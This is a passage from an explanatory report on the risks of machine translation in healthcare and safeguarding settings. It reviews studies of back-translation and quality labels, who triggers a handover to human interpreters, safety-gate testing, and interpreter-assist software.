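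| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels failed because the program rated translations too highly. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk of harm, it rated two as consistent with the English and five as keeping most of the meaning, so only two got the lowest label. Fantinuoli's system would need a similar program to determine when to ask for clarification, and if that program also rated translations too highly, the system would often continue translating when it should stop to ask.

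Doctors with back-translations were worse than those with quality labels at recognising good translations. Back-translation reduced the harm from errors but would cause more waiting, since doctors would call for a translator when they didn't need one. Although it caught more of the dangerous errors, doctors rated their confidence in using it at work at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the quality labels.

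Members of the public benefit from similar help, though not enough to make them reliable. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 translations of Covid advice were safe to share with a neighbour. Half were safe, so guessing would score 50%. Each person got one of four kinds of help:

| Help | Correct decisions |
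|---|---|
| Questions answered from both the original and the back-translation | 77% |
| Back-translation | 72% |
| Written explanation from an AI model | 69% |
| Highlighted errors | 65% |

Highlighting didn't significantly help, perhaps because it marked Spanish words that people couldn't read. The written explanations led people to change a right answer to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for back-translation. With most kinds of help, people remained better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

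Back-translation can also mislead, because the second translation may correct a mistake in the first or add a new one. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which back-translation made people more confident in their translations without improving them.

Both experiments used written text that people could study at leisure and tested help for the person whose words the software was translating. The nurse could back-translate her own question, but she still wouldn't know whether the mother's answer had come through correctly. The mother is better placed to check that. If the tablet showed her its Romanian transcript, she might notice "a plâns" where she had said "n-a plâns". But she would have to be able to read, know what the screen was for and look at it while holding a sick child. A caller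 to an emergency number usually has no transcript to look at.

Most apps offer staff no such help, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, show what can happen without it. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors read messages from a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something, and chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. In one message, she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, meaning that she had walked on a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested the picture of a wall of sticky notes.

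Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't recognise any of the kinds of error, including clumsy English that other English speakers had noticed in earlier checks. They chose the wrong picture more often when the translations were misleading, but were no less confident. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on the translations because they had no way to check them, not because they were sure the translations were right. A nurse with a translation app has the same problem, though a hospital is very different from a museum game. Telling her to be careful probably won't help much unless she also has a way to check the translation.

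### Who triggers the handover

If people can't reliably catch a machine's errors, they need a quick way to bring in a human interpreter. Some products already offer one, such as an automated interpreter from LanguageLine that can pass a conversation to a person (Haynes, 2026, *AI and Language Access in Health Care*). Someone or something still has to decide when to hand over, and advice differs.

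NCIHC (2024), an American council for healthcare interpreting, asks hospitals how they will let patients and staff choose between AI and a qualified interpreter each time. No Barrier, which sells AI medical interpreting, leaves the decision to the clinician in the room. Shankaran, the founder of the voice-agent company CallSphere, describes a telephone system that automatically transfers callers to a live interpreter if the conversation turns to a crisis.

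Any of these triggers can fail. A patient may not realise that the software has mistranslated her, and may not dare ask for an interpreter if her partner is beside her. A clinician may see that she is upset but hear only a calm, fluent sentence. Software that checks its own translation for signs of danger will miss the threat if it has turned "he'll kill me" into "he'll be cross with me". Checking the original words as well would be better, but won't help if the software transcribed them wrongly.

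It therefore makes sense to let the patient, the clinician or the software trigger a handover without the others' agreement. This will produce false alarms, but they are fairly cheap. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 routine appointments include a disclosure of abuse, and that the combined triggers catch 8 of them but also go off in 5% of the other appointments, causing about 50 unnecessary calls to an interpreter. Haynes reports that telephone interpreting costs Californian providers about $2 to $5 a minute, so 50 ten-minute calls would cost between $1,000 and $2,500, which is less worrying than the two missed disclosures.

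A trigger is also not much use if the patient then has to wait in a queue for an interpreter. If a conversation seems at all likely to become serious, staff should request the interpreter before they open the app.

### When a routine appointment turns into a disclosure

Suppose a midwife is using a translation app to book a pregnant woman's next scan. She offers Thursday, and the woman replies that Thursday is difficult because he'll be at home and he doesn't like her going out. If the midwife keeps asking about him through the app, it may mistranslate the woman's first account of abuse. If she stops and leaves the woman in silence for forty minutes while they wait for an interpreter, the woman may decide that she has already said too much.

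The midwife could use a few sentences that professionals had translated and checked in advance:

- "Thank you for telling me. I want to understand you properly, so I'm calling an interpreter."
- "Is it safe for us to talk here?"
- "Are you or your children in danger now?"
- "Would you prefer a woman to interpret?"

The woman can answer with a nod or a shake of the head, as long as the midwife knows what these mean to her. Shankaran describes a similar arrangement, in which CallSphere's system uses translator-reviewed phrases for critical messages.

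The midwife shouldn't use the translation app to ask who did what, when or how often, unless the danger is so immediate that she can't wait for an interpreter. If the woman keeps talking, it would be wrong to silence her. The app could keep a recording if she agrees and there is somewhere safe to store it, so that the interpreter or a court could work from her own words instead of the app's English translation.

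When the interpreter joins, the midwife should briefly explain what has happened and that nobody has confirmed the machine's version. The interpreter can then help the woman give her account from the beginning. But this means she has to say painful things twice, and any difference between the two versions could look like a change in her story, as it could have in the Afghan mother's case. The written record should therefore show which words came through the machine.

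Staff need to be more cautious about using machine translation for a question that comes up after the interpreter has hung up, because nobody will be coming to correct its mistakes. Ringing the interpreter back may seem excessive if the question is whether to take a tablet with food, but staff should call back for anything more serious.

### Safety gates

A hospital also has to decide whether a system is good enough to use at all. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes separate safety gates, so that a very high score on one could not make up for failing another. Before testing a system, evaluators would specify its intended use, and clinicians would decide which failures were critical. The tests would check, among other things, whether the system recognises important speech, keeps its meaning, detects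 danger and can bring in a human.

Average scores like LingualAI's can hide a single answer whose meaning was reversed in translation. A pass/fail test for life-threatening reversals would stop a hospital from using a system that got "Is she breathing?" wrong. In Hussein's hypothetical case, a Somali-speaking patient has a follow-up after an operation, and one missed warning sign could rule out the system even if its average results were good.

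Hussein describes the framework as an untested proposal. It covers healthcare systems that people talk to, not just translation software, and sets no universal thresholds. One practical difficulty is the number of tests needed. A system that misses one danger in ten would still get through ten test conversations without a miss 35% of the time. To be reasonably sure that the true miss rate is below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 test conversations without a miss. Running that many is feasible in Spanish but expensive in a language with few testers.

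Gates can also be too strict, because they ignore the harm from waiting. On the hypothetical arrest call, a gate might exclude a machine that would do less harm than a minute without translation. It would make more sense to use strict gates where an interpreter can join in reasonable time, and to compare expected losses where one can't. Hospitals should give human interpreters the same tests, since some might fail too.

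### Software that assists the interpreter

Software can also help a human interpreter who does all the interpreting. In *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting*, a pilot study, Tan, Braun and Orăsan (2025) recorded four scripted consultations between a kidney specialist and a patient. Four trainees interpreted between English and Chinese, with a different kind of help for each consultation. The researchers scored only their interpreting of the doctor's words:

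| What the interpreter saw | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|
| No text | 96.6 |
| Only numbers and medical terms, with translations | 97.1 |
| ChatGPT's summary of the transcript | 98.7 |
| The full transcript | 98.8 |

The score deducts points for errors according to their severity, so a rise from 96.6 to 98.8 means deductions fell by about two-thirds. Omissions fell by 74% with the full transcript.

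The trainees sometimes copied the software's mistakes. When the doctor prescribed 60 mg of a steroid a day, the transcript showed "60 minutes", and the interpreter repeated "60 minutes a day" to the patient. One interpreter had a correct transcript but still told the patient that his diabetes was well controlled, when the doctor had said the opposite.

Four trainees are too few to show how much experienced interpreters would gain. Tan and colleagues also didn't let them take notes, because note-taking would have interfered with eye tracking. Interpreters normally rely on notes for long turns, so the transcript may have helped mainly by replacing them. The recordings had no interruptions and paused after each turn, unlike a conversation with a frightened patient.

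Names may remain a weak point. *The interpreter as developer* (2026) describes an interpreter who built a support tool with an AI model's help and tested how well it captured 194 uses of specialist terms in a broadcast. The tool picked up nearly all the core physics vocabulary but missed rare names and multi-word terms. In a child protection interview, a missed name could be that of the person the child is accusing. The study doesn't show that the tool improved the interpreting.

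Antonyan (2026), in *Built to assist, not replace*, reports that more than 3,000 interpreters in 18 countries use Intercall, which shows them live transcripts and translations on screen. The article is promotional, and the number of users is weak evidence that the tool is accurate.

This kind of help is most useful when the hospital can wait for an interpreter. If it halved the human interpreter's chance of a serious error in the invented cases, the expected loss in the interview would fall from 3.75 to 2.75. On the arrest call it would fall only from 12 to 11, which is still higher than the machine's expected loss, because most of the harm there comes from the wait.

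### Whether interim use becomes permanent

The main objection to using a translation app until an interpreter is available is that the arrangement won't stay temporary. Apps are far cheaper than interpreters. Once patients and staff can use an app in the meantime, fewer of them will complain about the wait, and managers will feel less pressure to pay for interpreters. If bookings fall, some interpreters will find other work and the waits will grow. Comparing expected losses would then favour the app more strongly, even though the hospital's own decisions had caused the longer waits.

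Haynes finds that Californian health organisations are so far testing these tools to support human interpreters and translators, not to replace them. But she reports that new suppliers claim AI-assisted work can cut costs by 50% to 70%, which gives managers a strong reason to rely on the tools for more than support.

Even a little of this drift could cancel the benefit. In the invented interview, interim use had an expected loss of 3.25, only slightly lower than the human interpreter's 3.75. If the interpreter never joins, the conversation is machine-only, with an expected loss of 10. If this happened in more than about 7% of cases, the social workers would do better to wait for an interpreter every time.

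But many public service workers already use machine translation, usually with no training in it, as Vieira's survey found. If interim use were banned, much of this would probably continue and be harder to see. An official system could start only after staff had requested an interpreter, record when the interpreter joined, and report how often nobody did. A limit in minutes would be harder to stretch than "as soon as practicable", the wording of the American letter on machine-translated documents that Nguyen describes.

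These safeguards work only if somebody enforces them, which is doubtful when few English trusts have any policy on machine translation. Where enforcement is weak, the objection is much stronger for safeguarding interviews than for emergency calls. If interim use became machine-only on the invented arrest call, the expected loss would rise from 9 to 10, still below the 12 for waiting. In the interview, it would rise from 3.25 to 10. A service that can't guarantee the handover should therefore limit interim use to emergencies and keep safeguarding interviews for human interpreters.
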